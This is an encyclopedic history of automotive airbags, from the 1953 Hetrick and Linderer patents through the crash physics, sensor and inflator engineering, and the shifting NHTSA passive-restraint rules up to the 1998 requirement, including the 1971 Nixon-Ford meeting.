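# Automotive airbags from the 1950s patents to the 1998 United States requirement

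## What is a passive restraint, and who can require one?

An airbag is a fabric cushion, folded into a car's steering wheel or dashboard, that fills with gas within a few hundredths of a second when sensors detect a severe frontal crash. It is one kind of passive restraint, a device that protects a car's occupants in a crash without their having to do anything. An ordinary seat belt is not a passive restraint because occupants have to buckle it.

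The American engineer John Hetrick patented an airbag in 1953. Federal law has required airbags for the driver and front passenger of every new car since September 1997, the start of the 1998 model year. In the 1983 Supreme Court ruling *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, Justice White counted about 60 official notices in which regulators had by then imposed, amended, withdrawn, reinstated and again withdrawn a requirement for passive restraints.

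### The second collision

When a car hits a wall, the people inside keep moving at nearly the car's original speed until they hit the windshield, steering wheel, dashboard or one another, or are thrown from the car. Safety researchers call this the second collision. It happens a fraction of a second after the first impact, and nobody can prevent it by bracing. *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts* (Bigelow, 1979) identified it as the main cause of death and injury in car accidents. Bigelow worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the US Department of Transportation that sets vehicle safety standards.

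*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2015), an NHTSA evaluation, describes the timing of a crash into a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. The front bumper stops at once and the metal behind it begins to crumple. For about the first 50 milliseconds, the passenger compartment keeps moving at close to 30 miles an hour and the occupants stay in their seats. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, the compartment slows to a stop. An unbelted driver, still traveling at close to the original speed, flies forward into an interior that has slowed or stopped.

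Stopping over too short a distance injures the driver. Average deceleration equals the square of the speed divided by twice the stopping distance, so stopping in a tenth of the distance produces ten times the average deceleration. For example, at 30 miles an hour (13.4 meters per second), a chest that stops within 5 centimeters undergoes an average deceleration of about 180 times gravity, compared with about 15 times gravity over 60 centimeters.

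Belts and airbags both let an occupant stop more gradually. A belt ties the occupant to the car's structure early in the crash, so the person slows down while the front of the car is still crumpling, which engineers call "ride-down." The webbing stretches a little too. Belts also keep people inside the vehicle. According to Kahane, ejection nearly quadruples the risk of death in a crash, all else being equal.

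An airbag must fill within those first 50 milliseconds, before the occupant reaches it. It then cushions the head and chest, while vents let gas escape so that the bag yields under the load. Because airbags must inflate so quickly, the fabric in those of the 1980s and 1990s could leave its housing at 200 miles an hour or more, which endangered anyone sitting within a few inches of it. A frontal airbag helps mainly in frontal crashes, whereas a belt also works when a car rolls over. Kahane therefore treats the belt as the basic protection and the airbag as a supplement.

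### Manual belts and automatic belts

American carmakers had made front lap belts standard by about 1964 and added separate shoulder belts around 1968. Only 15 to 25 percent of people who buckled the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. From the 1974 model year, cars came with the single lap-and-shoulder belt that is still in use. All of these are manual belts. Kahane estimates that a lap belt alone reduces the risk of death for front-seat occupants of cars by 27 percent, and the combined belt by 45 percent. The estimates come from comparing two people in the front seats of the same car, with one as a control for the other, which removes most of the bias that would arise if belt wearers had milder crashes.

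An automatic belt wraps around the occupant when the door closes. In some designs, a motor runs the shoulder strap along a track above the door. In others, the strap hangs from the door and falls into place. Many versions covered only the shoulder and came with a lap belt that the occupant still had to buckle by hand. Kahane estimates that these versions reduced deaths by 32 percent, averaged over people who fastened the lap belt and people who did not.

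Whether occupants could detach an automatic belt mattered more than its mechanism. In 1987, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, inspected 253 parked cars with automatic lap-and-shoulder belts. In over 99 percent of them, somebody had unbuckled the belt, so it worked like a manual one. Of 753 automatic shoulder belts in the same survey, more than 95 percent were still connected. Car owners cannot routinely disconnect an airbag as they can a detachable belt.

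### Why regulators wanted a device that needed no cooperation

By the late 1970s almost every American car had seat belts, but few people wore them. NHTSA observed drivers in 19 cities and found 19 percent wearing belts in 1976, 13 percent in 1978 and 11 percent in 1979. The cities were not a random sample, so these percentages may not match the national rates, but other counts also found low use. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reported that, among about 54,000 drivers NHTSA had observed at traffic signals in 11 cities, 29.2 percent of those in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 19.8 percent of those in 1977 models. The agency blamed cumbersome belt design.

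Regulators and safety groups had already tried to get more people to wear seat belts. The National Safety Council ran a large "Buckle Up for Safety" campaign in 1968, but a National Academies review found no record of its effect on belt use. From 1972, new cars had a buzzer and a warning light to remind people to buckle up. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) describes an early comparison of 1972 cars with and without these reminders, which found no significant difference in belt use.

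The next step was the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the front occupants had buckled up. It worked only briefly. Bigelow reports that belt use in 1974 cars fell from 76 percent in February 1974 to 43 percent by June 1975, after Congress had turned against the device. Between 15 and 40 percent of the interlocks malfunctioned, which probably contributed to the decline.

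Efforts to require belt use by law did no better. In 1973 and 1974 legislators introduced about 50 belt-use bills in 27 states, and all of them failed except a Maine bill about school buses. Only one of roughly 40 bills in the following two years became law, and it prohibited Wisconsin's motor vehicle department from requiring people to wear belts. No state had a general belt law in force until New York's took effect in December 1984.

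NHTSA's surveys of public attitudes suggested why a passive device might succeed where earlier efforts had failed. Between 20 and 40 percent of people opposed wearing manual belts. A larger group had no objection in principle but forgot to wear them or found them a nuisance. A restraint that worked by default would protect this larger group, because inertia would lead them to leave it in place.

The agency estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. Two years later, Bigelow estimated that universal belt wearing could save 15,000 to 20,000 lives. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary belts, if everyone had worn them, would have done at least as much good as passive restraints. Regulators turned to passive restraints because they did not believe everyone would wear a belt.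 That belief was hard to dispute in 1979, though it looks odd now that front-seat belt use is so high. It was 91.3 percent in 2025, according to a NHTSA figure cited by the Marist Poll.

### What the 1966 Act allows NHTSA to require

NHTSA's power over car design comes from the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, which Congress passed after a Senate committee concluded that voluntary safety standards had largely failed. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to issue safety standards for new vehicles. This job soon moved to the Secretary of Transportation, who delegated it to NHTSA. Each standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell by testing whether a car passes. Standard 208 covers protecting occupants in a crash, and all the passive restraint rules were versions of it.

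Congress defined a standard as a minimum for performance. Carmakers were therefore always free to fit airbags before anyone required them. Because standards concerned performance, NHTSA usually specified a result and let the manufacturer choose the device. Under Standard 208, a passive system had to keep the forces on crash-test dummies within set limits when the car struck a barrier at 30 miles an hour. Bigelow explained that manufacturers could use airbags, automatic belts or anything else they could develop to meet this requirement.

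In practice, a performance standard could amount to a design requirement. When NHTSA first added passive protection to Standard 208 in 1970, only the airbag could meet the standard, so the rule effectively required airbags. Within a year, companies had proposed belt designs that seemed able to pass, and the agency accommodated them. No federal requirement in force explicitly named the airbag until 1997.

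The Act makes it illegal to sell a new car that fails a standard in force. The original fines were up to $1,000 per vehicle, with a maximum of $400,000 for any related series of violations. NHTSA later estimated the cost of carrying out its passive restraint requirement at about $1 billion, so a large manufacturer could have found it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. The government could also seek a court order to stop the sales, which was a stronger deterrent.

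States have a smaller role. While a federal standard is in force, no state may keep a different standard for the same aspect of a car's performance. This is preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. But Congress also wrote that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue manufacturers. How those two clauses fit together became a serious question once people began to sue over cars without airbags. States also kept control of belt-use laws, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) made the survival of the agency's passive restraint requirement depend on how many states passed such laws.

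### How a rule begins and ends

NHTSA sets standards through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invites written comments from anyone. It may also hold public hearings. It then publishes a final rule with its reasons and a starting date. By default, that date falls between 180 days and one year after the rule is issued, but the agency can choose another if it explains why. It allowed much longer for passive restraints, and the 1977 rule first applied to large cars of the 1982 model year.

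Withdrawing a rule, which lawyers call rescission, takes the same steps as issuing one. The agency has to build a record to support the change and cannot simply stop enforcing the rule. In February 1981 the Secretary of Transportation reopened the passive restraint question. In April NHTSA postponed the first deadline by a year and proposed dropping the requirement. It took comments, held hearings and later that year issued a final rule rescinding the requirement.

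### Congress, the White House and the courts

Congress can rewrite the statute. In 1974 it barred NHTSA from requiring the ignition interlock or accepting it as a way to meet a standard. It also gave itself the power to veto, by a resolution of both houses, any future standard that a manufacturer could satisfy with something other than belts. Congress also controls funding. In 1974 it refused the Department of Transportation $5 million to reward states that passed belt laws, and in 1979 a large majority of the House voted to stop NHTSA from spending anything on a restraint standard that did not let buyers choose manual belts.

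The President influences the requirement mainly by appointing the Secretary of Transportation, whom the President can dismiss at any time. Under Gerald Ford, Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement in December 1976. Jimmy Carter's Secretary, Brock Adams, issued a new one within months of taking office, and Ronald Reagan's, Andrew Lewis, reopened the matter within weeks. In a partial dissent from White's opinion, Justice William Rehnquist argued that a new administration chosen by voters may properly weigh the same costs and benefits differently, as long as it stays within the statute.

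Anyone a safety order will harm has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it, and the losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Carmakers challenged new rules this way, and insurers challenged a rescission. The judges apply arbitrary and capricious review, which tests whether the agency gave adequate reasons, not whether they would have made the same choice. Justice White wrote that an agency fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise. The court cannot supply better reasons for the agency, and it applies the same test whether the agency adds or removes a rule.

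A court can also hold the agency to the wording of the Act. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted NHTSA's case for requiring passive restraints but found that part of the testing procedure was not "objective," as the Act required. The requirement could not take effect until the agency had fixed that part of the procedure.

### Chronology

The 1998 model year began about 45 years after the first airbag patents and 28 years after the first federal proposal, in 1969.

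| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1953 | John Hetrick receives a US patent for an automotive "safety cushion" |
| September 1966 | The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act becomes law |
| February 1967 | Federal regulators issue Standard 208, which requires seat belts |
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes requiring passive restraints |
| 1972 | The department sets a deadline of August 1975 for passive protection in all front seats |
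| October 1974 | Congress bans the ignition interlock and gives itself a veto over passive restraint rules |
| December 1976 | Secretary Coleman suspends the passive restraint requirement |
| 1977 | Secretary Adams issues a new requirement, for model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | NHTSA delays and then rescinds the requirement |
| June 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the rescission arbitrary and capricious |
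| July 1984 | NHTSA orders a phase-in of passive restraints from September 1986 |
| September 1993 | NHTSA publishes the rule requiring airbags in all new cars |
| September 1997 | The airbag requirement takes effect for all new cars, from the 1998 model year |

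## Why did a working airbag take until the late 1960s?

Inventors thought of the airbag well before anyone could make one inflate in time. A driver's bag has to fill in about 30 milliseconds, and before that the sensor has only about 10 milliseconds to distinguish a crash from a pothole. The patents of the early 1950s described devices that could do neither. No company spent heavily on the problem until 1964. Engineers found workable sensors and inflators between 1966 and 1969, largely by borrowing technology from weapons and rockets.

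### The patents of 1953

In the spring of 1952, John Hetrick, an engineering technician from Newport, Pennsylvania, swerved to avoid a rock and put his family's car in a ditch. He and his wife threw out their hands to keep their daughter from hitting the dashboard. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* recounts that he began sketching that night. He remembered a wartime accident in which compressed air escaping from a torpedo had blown its canvas cover to the ceiling.

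Hetrick's patent, *Safety cushion assembly for automotive vehicles* (Google Patents), describes a purely mechanical device. A spring holds back a weight on rollers inside a cylinder. When the car slows sharply, the weight keeps rolling forward, pulls a rod and slides a valve open. Air then flows through pipes from a pressurized tank to cushions on the steering wheel, dashboard and glove compartment. The owner can fill the tank at a service station. A latch keeps the valve open until somebody pulls a knob to reset it. Hetrick wanted the cushions to inflate under heavy braking as well as in collisions.

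In Munich, Walter Linderer had applied for a German patent in 1951. He received it on November 12, 1953, according to Zwischengas' *Der Airbag im Oldtimer und er lebe ewig*. Linderer also used compressed air but triggered it electrically. A blow to the bumper closed a contact, which opened the valve on the air tank, according to the German patent office's summary, *Einrichtung zum Schutze von in Fahrzeugen befindlichen Personen gegen Verletzungen bei Zusammenstößen* (2010).

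Neither man was the first to think of cushioning a crash with air. Snyder, Young and Snow (1968), in *Experimental Impact Protection with Advanced Automotive Restraint Systems*, trace the idea to a 1935 patent for a pneumatic airplane seat. They add that military aircrew occasionally inflated their life vests or rafts just before a crash landing, as Snyder's own bomber crew did in 1951. Those crews knew the crash was coming, but a car's airbag system has to detect it automatically.

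### From crash to cushion

Invention & Technology describes the system that American cars used by the mid-1990s. Crash sensors sit near the front of the car, and a "safing" sensor usually sits in the passenger compartment. Current reaches the airbag only if at least one sensor of each kind closes, so a knock to the bumper alone should not set it off.

The current fires an initiator, a tiny charge similar to the primer in a rifle cartridge. The initiator lights a solid propellant, usually sodium azide, which burns to produce nitrogen. A metal screen cools the gas and catches the cinders. The bag breaks through its cover and fills to 2.3 cubic feet (65 liters) in about 30 milliseconds, a rate of more than 2,000 liters a second.

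The driver then hits the bag and squeezes the nitrogen out through vents over the next 45 milliseconds. The escaping gas carries away the energy of the driver's forward motion. A passenger's bag is about twice as big and takes slightly longer to fill.

### How much time there is

David Breed, an engineer whose family company made crash sensors, gives a rule of thumb for the driver's side in *Passenger compartment sensor requiring substantial velocity change* (1986). In a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier, the bag must start restraining the driver by the time the driver has moved forward about 5 inches (12.7 centimeters).

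If the car stops evenly over 0.6 meters, it decelerates at the 15 times gravity worked out earlier, or about 150 meters per second squared. An unbelted driver keeps going at the original speed and moves forward relative to the car by ½*at*², where *a* is the car's deceleration and *t* is the time since impact. This distance reaches 0.127 meters when *t* = √(2 × 0.127 / 150), or about 41 milliseconds. If the bag takes 30 milliseconds to fill, the sensor has about 11 milliseconds to detect the crash.

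| Time after impact | Speed of the car | Driver's movement inside the car | Airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 30 mph | 0 cm | Folded |
| 11 ms | 26 mph | 0.9 cm | Sensor must fire |
| 41 ms | 16 mph | 12.7 cm | Full, and the driver reaches it |
| 86 ms | 1 mph | The bag is slowing the driver | Venting ends |
| 90 ms | 0 mph | | |

A passenger who can safely move 10 inches instead of 5 gains only 17 milliseconds, because the distance moved grows with the square of the time.

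The calculation simplifies real crashes. In the barrier crash that Kahane describes, the passenger compartment barely slows at first, so the occupants start moving later than in the calculation. But a sensor in the compartment also gets its signal later, which is one reason to put sensors at the front. The calculation also treats the driver as a loose block that slides without friction, and it ignores any braking before the crash, which can move people forward.

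### Telling a crash from a pothole

Hetrick's sensor was too slow for an 11-millisecond limit. A loose weight moves forward relative to the car as an unbelted driver does, so it travels at most 9 millimeters in 11 milliseconds. Within that distance, Hetrick's weight had to pull a valve open while a spring pulled it back. A weaker spring would have made the sensor faster, but the cushions would then have inflated at every emergency stop, while the driver was still trying to steer.

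Linderer's bumper contact would have closed almost at once, but contact with a bumper is a poor measure of how severe a crash is. Breed gives the example of a car that snaps off a pole. The bumper may lose 12 miles an hour before the pole breaks, while the people inside hardly slow down. He considered an airbag necessary when an occupant would hit the interior at 12 miles an hour or more. In the calculation above, the car has lost less than 4 miles an hour when the sensor must fire, so the sensor has to predict from the first moments of a crash that it will be severe.

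A good airbag sensor must respond to the car's change in speed, which is the deceleration added up over time, rather than to the force of the jolt alone. A wheel hitting a pothole might jolt the car at 20 times gravity for 2 milliseconds, which changes its speed by less than 1 mile an hour. A 30-mile-an-hour crash might produce only 15 times gravity, but for much longer.

The ball-in-tube sensor does this with a steel ball in a smooth, close-fitting tube. A magnet holds the ball at one end. In a crash the ball breaks away and moves forward, but only as fast as air can leak past it. If air resistance controls its motion, the distance it travels is roughly (*m*/*c*) × ∫(*a* − *b*) d*t*, where *m* is the ball's mass, *c* the resistance of the air, *a* the car's deceleration and *b* the deceleration needed to overcome the magnet. After a brief jolt the magnet pulls the ball back, but a sustained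 one carries it to the far end, where the gold-plated ball bridges two electrical contacts (Breed, Husby and Thuen, 1993, *Gas damped crash sensor*). The gold prevents corrosion during the years the sensor may sit unused.

The sensor's design came from military fuzes, which also have to tell one kind of acceleration from another. Most accounts credit Allen Breed, who had founded a company in 1961 to make safety and arming devices for weapons. The Truth About Cars' *Automotive Archaeology* (2014) dates his sensor to around 1967 and puts its manufacturing cost at $5. Lemelson-MIT's *Allen Breed* gives 1968, and Invention & Technology gives 1969. *Meet the MIT Alumnus Who Helped Make Airbags a Reality* (Fox, 2015) instead credits Allen's brother David, who had redesigned a mortar fuze for his MIT thesis. The brothers ran the company together, so both probably contributed.

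Their sensor did not solve the problem for every position in the car. As late as 1984, when he applied for his patent, David Breed argued that every known mechanical sensor mounted away from the crumpling front responded to the level of deceleration and could be triggered by driving over a curb or railroad track. He was promoting a replacement, but his examples included the sensor that General Motors had used in its airbag cars in the 1970s.

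### Filling the bag

Compressed air was slow because gas leaving a high-pressure tank cannot pass through the valve faster than the speed of sound. The amount that escapes each second therefore depends on the size of the opening and the pressure behind it. Hetrick planned to use service-station air, perhaps at 150 pounds per square inch. Ford engineers timed the inflation of rubber life rafts in the late 1950s, and the results supported colleagues who thought inflation in 40 milliseconds was impossible.

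One solution was to raise the pressure and open the tank explosively. In 1966 Ford learned of a detonating valve that the US Army had developed at its White Sands missile range in New Mexico. Ford was soon working with Eaton, Yale and Towne, an industrial supplier now called Eaton, on a system that stored nitrogen at 3,500 pounds per square inch. That pressure could push more than 20 times as much gas through the same opening as Hetrick's tank could. A charge about as powerful as a .22-caliber rifle shell opened the tank and released the gas into a nylon bag of 9 to 10 cubic feet. *Automatic Inflatable Occupant Restraint System* (Kemmerer, Chute and Hass, 1968) gave a target of 40 milliseconds for the whole operation.

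That might be fast enough for a passenger, who sits well back from the dashboard. It was too slow for the driver in the calculation above, because it would leave the sensor only one millisecond to detect the crash. A high-pressure vessel was also heavy, and a steering wheel has little room for one.

The alternative was to make the gas on the spot by burning something. Ford and Eaton had avoided this because they feared heat and poisonous fumes. In 1968 researchers at Thiokol, which made rocket motors, began adapting solid propellants to airbags. According to The Truth About Cars, John Pietz, a chemist at Talley Defense Systems, began working with sodium azide the same year, after General Motors asked his company for something quicker than compressed air.

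Some propellants were too slow. Commercial Motor's *Safety cushion inflation system* (1969) reported that an Olin Corporation prototype using a thimbleful of explosive powder took 40 to 50 milliseconds to fill a cushion of just 1 cubic foot.

Sodium azide is a solid that breaks down into sodium and nitrogen gas when it burns (2NaN₃ → 2Na + 3N₂). A metal oxide mixed into the propellant takes up the sodium, which would otherwise be dangerously reactive. Filling a 65-liter bag with nitrogen at room temperature would take about 120 grams of azide, but less is needed because the gas is hot. The inflator can therefore fit in the hub of a steering wheel.

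Testimony from a chemical manufacturer explains why engineers settled on sodium azide. S. M. Istvanffy of Canadian Industries, which had made the compound for nearly 40 years, told the Secretary of Transportation in 1976 that it stays stable up to 250 degrees Celsius, burns at an adjustable rate and gives off pure nitrogen (quoted in Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Background Manual On The Occupant Restraint Issue*, 1978). His laboratory had tried shock waves and powerful detonators without making the propellant explode. He acknowledged that the azide is poisonous, but the inflator keeps it sealed in. Istvanffy's company stood to sell a great deal of it, though carmakers did go on to use it for decades.

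### A bag that gives way

Without vents, a bag would act like a spring, absorbing the driver's energy and then throwing the driver back into the seat. Ford and Eaton's first round of tests showed that the bag needed to deflate quickly, and the small bags that Snyder and colleagues tested in 1967 already emptied as the occupant moved into them.

The Truth About Cars lists a venting bag among Allen Breed's early contributions, made from two layers of folded fabric that let the gas escape. But according to Lemelson-MIT, he patented a bag that vents as it inflates in 1991. Breed evidently refined venting long after others had introduced it.

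### Who did the work

For a decade after Hetrick's patent, car companies showed little interest in airbags, and the people who cared about them had little money. Hetrick's wife wrote to all the car companies in Detroit. Some sent forms, which the couple filled in, but they heard nothing more. In 1955 David Peter Hass wrote his master's thesis on a gas-filled airbag at Chrysler's engineering institute, and Chrysler assigned him to automatic transmissions. Ford and General Motors experimented with airbags in the late 1950s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's entry for 1957 records "disappointing" results at Ford, which then let the work lapse.

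Carl Clark, a researcher at the Martin aircraft company, came to airbags from work on spaceflight. *Impact Protection With the “Airstop” Restraint System* (Clark, Blechschmidt and Gordon, 1964) describes his team's system, which surrounded aircraft passengers with air cushions. The team tested it by deliberately crashing a DC-7 airliner. The bags were inflated beforehand, so the system did not have to detect the crash or inflate them during it. The instruments failed, but the dummies with airbags fared better than the others, some of which were decapitated.

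In Japan, the inventor Yasuzaburo Kobori (born 1899) designed a complete airbag system and patented it in several countries. The Japan Automotive Hall of Fame's *Yasuzaburo Kobori* includes time-lapse photographs of one of his bags working, taken in 1965 by a Ministry of Defense test group. The photographs do not establish that the system could detect a crash on the road.

Eaton hired Hass in 1964 to run a multimillion-dollar study of whether airbags were feasible. Eaton's engineers tested a pre-inflated bag, then worked with Ford on bags triggered by sensors. In 42 crash tests, the system cut the deceleration of dummies' heads and chests by 40 to 50 percent and the load on their lap belts by 50 to 70 percent.

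In May and June 1967, Snyder and colleagues strapped anesthetized baboons to a sled at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico and stopped it from speeds of 48 to 64 miles an hour. An airbag a third of the usual size inflated in front of them in 20 milliseconds. Kemmerer and colleagues reported that animals with airbags survived a deceleration of 57 times gravity, whereas the best of the other restraints they compared had produced fatal injuries at 40 times gravity. The tests were good evidence that an airbag could protect a body, but weaker evidence that it would work in a car, because an electrical signal from the sled's brake set off the bag at exactly the right moment.

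The baboons and the Ford dummies also wore lap belts, so the prototypes were supplements to a belt. The results did not show how well an airbag would protect someone not wearing a belt, which regulators would soon want it to do.

Eaton showed its system to federal regulators in 1968 and told them it "could be ready in three to four years." Eaton had taken about four years to reach that point with an idea that Hass had set out in 1955, so lack of interest in Detroit probably explains much of the first decade of delay. An earlier program might still have stalled, since the Army's valve reached Ford only in 1966 and nobody had yet tried rocket propellants.

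### What still went wrong around 1970

Ford and Eaton concluded in 1968 that they had shown the airbag to be feasible, and Ford planned to offer it on its full-size 1971 models. By late 1969, Ford's chief body engineer, Stuart Frey, was reporting "serious performance deficiencies" in the hardware meant for production. The bags worked poorly in angled crashes, and their inflation could bend the instrument panel and break the windshield. In *The biomechanical development of injury-attenuating motor vehicle design*, Patrick (1970), an expert on crash injuries, still counted the air cushion among experimental restraints, though he thought it was probably the most promising of them.

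Noise was a widespread concern. Inflating airbags in a small car produced 160 decibels, louder than a shotgun, and raised the air pressure inside by more than 1 pound per square inch in 14 milliseconds. Human volunteers at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio had no significant injury or hearing loss, but General Motors found that several bags inflating together could shatter the car's windows. Its engineers were still studying the problem in 1974, when *An Investigation of the Noise and Overpressure* compared the effects with different windows open (Hickling, 1974).

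Accidental firing was harder to rule out. Eaton announced in 1969 that its airbags had been through more than two million miles of testing. Two million miles is what 200 cars cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. If one airbag in 10,000 fired by mistake each year, a test of that length would probably not include a single misfire, but a fleet of 80 million cars would have 8,000 a year. General Motors concluded that an airbag had to be more reliable than a spacecraft. A less sensitive sensor would prevent accidental firings but might miss real crashes.

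Volkswagen's engineers warned in *Development Problems with Inflatable Restraints in Small Passenger Vehicles* (1972) that scaling down a large car's airbag system would not be enough to make an acceptable one for a small car.

The worst problem was the danger to out-of-position occupants, people so close to the airbag when it inflates that it can injure or kill them. Children on the front seat often stood or leaned forward, and hard braking could throw them against the dashboard just before a crash. In Ford's tests, child-size dummies with their faces near the bag received the equivalent of fatal injuries. A bag that inflated more slowly would have hit them less hard, but it would have inflated too late to protect everyone else.

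In *Special Problems and Considerations in the Development of Air Cushion Restraint Systems*, General Motors engineers Klove and Oglesby (1972) described "variable inflation" as one response to the problem of protecting children and out-of-position occupants, but still listed both groups among the technical problems. Six years later, after two and a half years of federally funded research, the research company Calspan announced an experimental bag for small cars that drew some of its air from the passenger compartment and slowed its inflation if it touched somebody.

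## Why did the first federal rules fail?

Between 1969 and 1976, federal regulators adopted or proposed seven different deadlines for passive restraints, and carmakers never had to meet any of them. The earliest deadlines were too soon for anyone to build what the rules required. A President, then a court, then Congress stopped later ones. By the end of 1976, the Secretary of Transportation accepted that airbags worked and were worth their cost, but still declined to require them.

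### Haddon's case and the 1969 notice

William Haddon, a public health specialist, was the first head of the agency that became NHTSA. When a senator asked him whether shoulder belts would only give people one more belt to ignore, Haddon defended the belts but said he would far prefer standards that needed no cooperation from the user. He compared such standards to pasteurizing milk and chlorinating water, which protect people who never think about them. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) quotes this exchange and covers the following years in detail. Albaum was an insurance executive and board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and he says he is not neutral, but he worked from the official files and White House papers.

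Eaton's airbag gave Haddon a device that fitted his argument. At a meeting with Eaton and the carmakers in July 1968, he called passive protection "the way to go whenever possible." He also said he would welcome an airbag even if it still needed a lap belt, and he warned against forcing the industry to adopt a device before anyone had fully evaluated it, but his successors abandoned both positions.

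Haddon resigned in February 1969 at the request of John Volpe, President Nixon's new Secretary of Transportation. Volpe had doubts about the airbag. Joan Claybrook, who had been Haddon's assistant, told Albaum that the remaining staff got an advisory council to request an airbag presentation at a time when Volpe would be in the room. They showed test films, and Volpe became a supporter.

On July 2, 1969, the agency published a notice entitled "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems." It described the airbag as in its final stages of development and proposed requiring passive restraints by January 1, 1972. This optimistic deadline matched Eaton's 1968 forecast, but a Ford spokesman had said that year that ten years was more likely. At the first public meeting on the notice, in August 1969, Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag outside the hall, but it did not inflate when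 he pushed the button.

### A deadline that kept moving

Volpe wanted the agency's next head to favor airbags, and he chose Douglas Toms, the director of motor vehicles for Washington State. Toms's proposal of May 1970 went well beyond the prototypes, which had relied on lap belts. He wanted protection for every seat in frontal, side and rollover crashes, without any belt. Only 20 to 30 percent of people wore lap belts, he explained, and an airbag that depended on a belt would do too little for the rest. He also opposed letting carmakers try airbags as optional equipment, because Ford's experience with safety features in 1956 had persuaded him that the public would not buy them.

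The final version of the rule required what it called "complete passive protection." Dummies in every seat had to stay within the injury limits when the car hit a wall at 30 miles an hour, head-on or at an angle of up to 30 degrees, and when a moving barrier struck its side at 20 miles an hour. No part of a dummy could extend outside the car when it rolled over at 30 miles an hour. Soft-top convertibles could not pass the rollover test, and carmakers were also having trouble with steel roofs.

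In the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court's ruling on the carmakers' challenge to the rule, the judges counted 24 notices in the series by late 1972. The main deadlines were these:

| Notice | Passive protection in front seats | Complete passive protection |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 (proposal) | January 1972 | January 1972 |
| May 1970 (proposal) | January 1973 | January 1973 |
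| November 1970 (rule) | July 1973 | July 1974 |
| March 1971 (rule) | August 1973 | August 1975 |
| February 1972 (rule) | August 1975 | August 1975 |
| March 1974 (proposal) | Start of the 1977 model year | Dropped |
| June 1976 (proposal) | No earlier than September 1977 | Dropped |

In August 1970, carmakers told the agency how soon they thought they could provide passive protection. Renault offered it for front passengers by January 1974, and Volkswagen and the Japanese manufacturers by January 1975. Chrysler said it could meet the standard by 1975. General Motors planned to make airbags standard on all its cars in the fall of 1974. American Motors thought it could protect front passengers by the 1976 model year. Even Eaton, which hoped to sell the airbags, said the industry could not meet the timetable for every size of car and every direction of crash, and suggested concentrating on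 frontal crashes.

Toms's first binding deadline, July 1973, was therefore at least a year too early for most of the industry. A rule that covered only frontal crashes and front seats, with a deadline in the fall of 1975, would have required little more than most companies said they could deliver. NHTSA moved toward such a rule in stages, but by the time it reached one, the companies had withdrawn their offers.

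### The Oval Office, April 1971

On April 27, 1971, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, met for 35 minutes with Nixon and his domestic policy adviser, John Ehrlichman. Nixon secretly taped the conversation. PBS's *Rollover* reproduces the National Archives transcript, which has many gaps where the archivists could not make out the words.

Nixon began by telling his visitors that his views on the environment and consumer protection were "extremely pro-business" and that his administration was often "fighting a delaying action." Henry Ford complained that the Department of Transportation ignored costs and kept changing its instructions. Iacocca, who did most of the talking after that, predicted that federal requirements and inflation would push the price of a Pinto, Ford's cheapest car, from $1,919 to nearly $3,000 by 1975, and that Japanese companies would take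 the market. He said that Ford had already finished designing its 1973 cars, and that the company had removed the explosive charge from its test airbags because no one there would volunteer to drive with one.

Iacocca wanted the department to weigh costs, set priorities and let Ford change a third of its models at a time. More urgently, Ford had until the following Monday to challenge the passive restraint rule in court, and Iacocca said department officials had encouraged him to do so. Ehrlichman suggested that the department could suspend its order instead. In the audible parts of the tape, Nixon promised only to look into it. He told Ehrlichman to deal with Volpe and said he would not judge the airbag question until he had heard the other side.

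Ehrlichman described what happened next in sworn testimony in 1994, in a lawsuit against General Motors. He said Nixon told him to order Volpe to stop the airbag rules. Volpe refused to accept the order from anyone but the President and sent Nixon a handwritten note telling him he was making a serious mistake. Nixon met the chairman of General Motors the next day, then saw Volpe and confirmed the order.

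A memorandum from the time supports this testimony, which would be weak evidence alone because it was given 23 years after the event. On August 9, 1971, another Nixon aide, Peter Flanigan, reported to the President that he and Ehrlichman had passed on to Volpe "your wish that no action be taken making airbags mandatory." They had also asked that Toms stop discussing airbags in public.

Volpe saved the requirement by agreeing to postpone it. After talks with the carmakers, Nixon approved a deadline of the 1977 model year, then moved it up to 1976 at Volpe's request. Flanigan told him that the companies found the new rule "entirely acceptable" but would say in public that they had wanted a later date. Until the 1976 deadline, carmakers could fit seat belts with an ignition interlock. Volpe reported that Ford and Chrysler expected to prove that the interlock saved as many lives as airbags, and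 that the airbag requirement would then eventually disappear.

NHTSA proposed the change on October 1, 1971, and adopted it the following February. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader suspected that the White House was behind it and sued to make Volpe release the correspondence. A judge refused to order its release, ruling that the documents were internal to the government.

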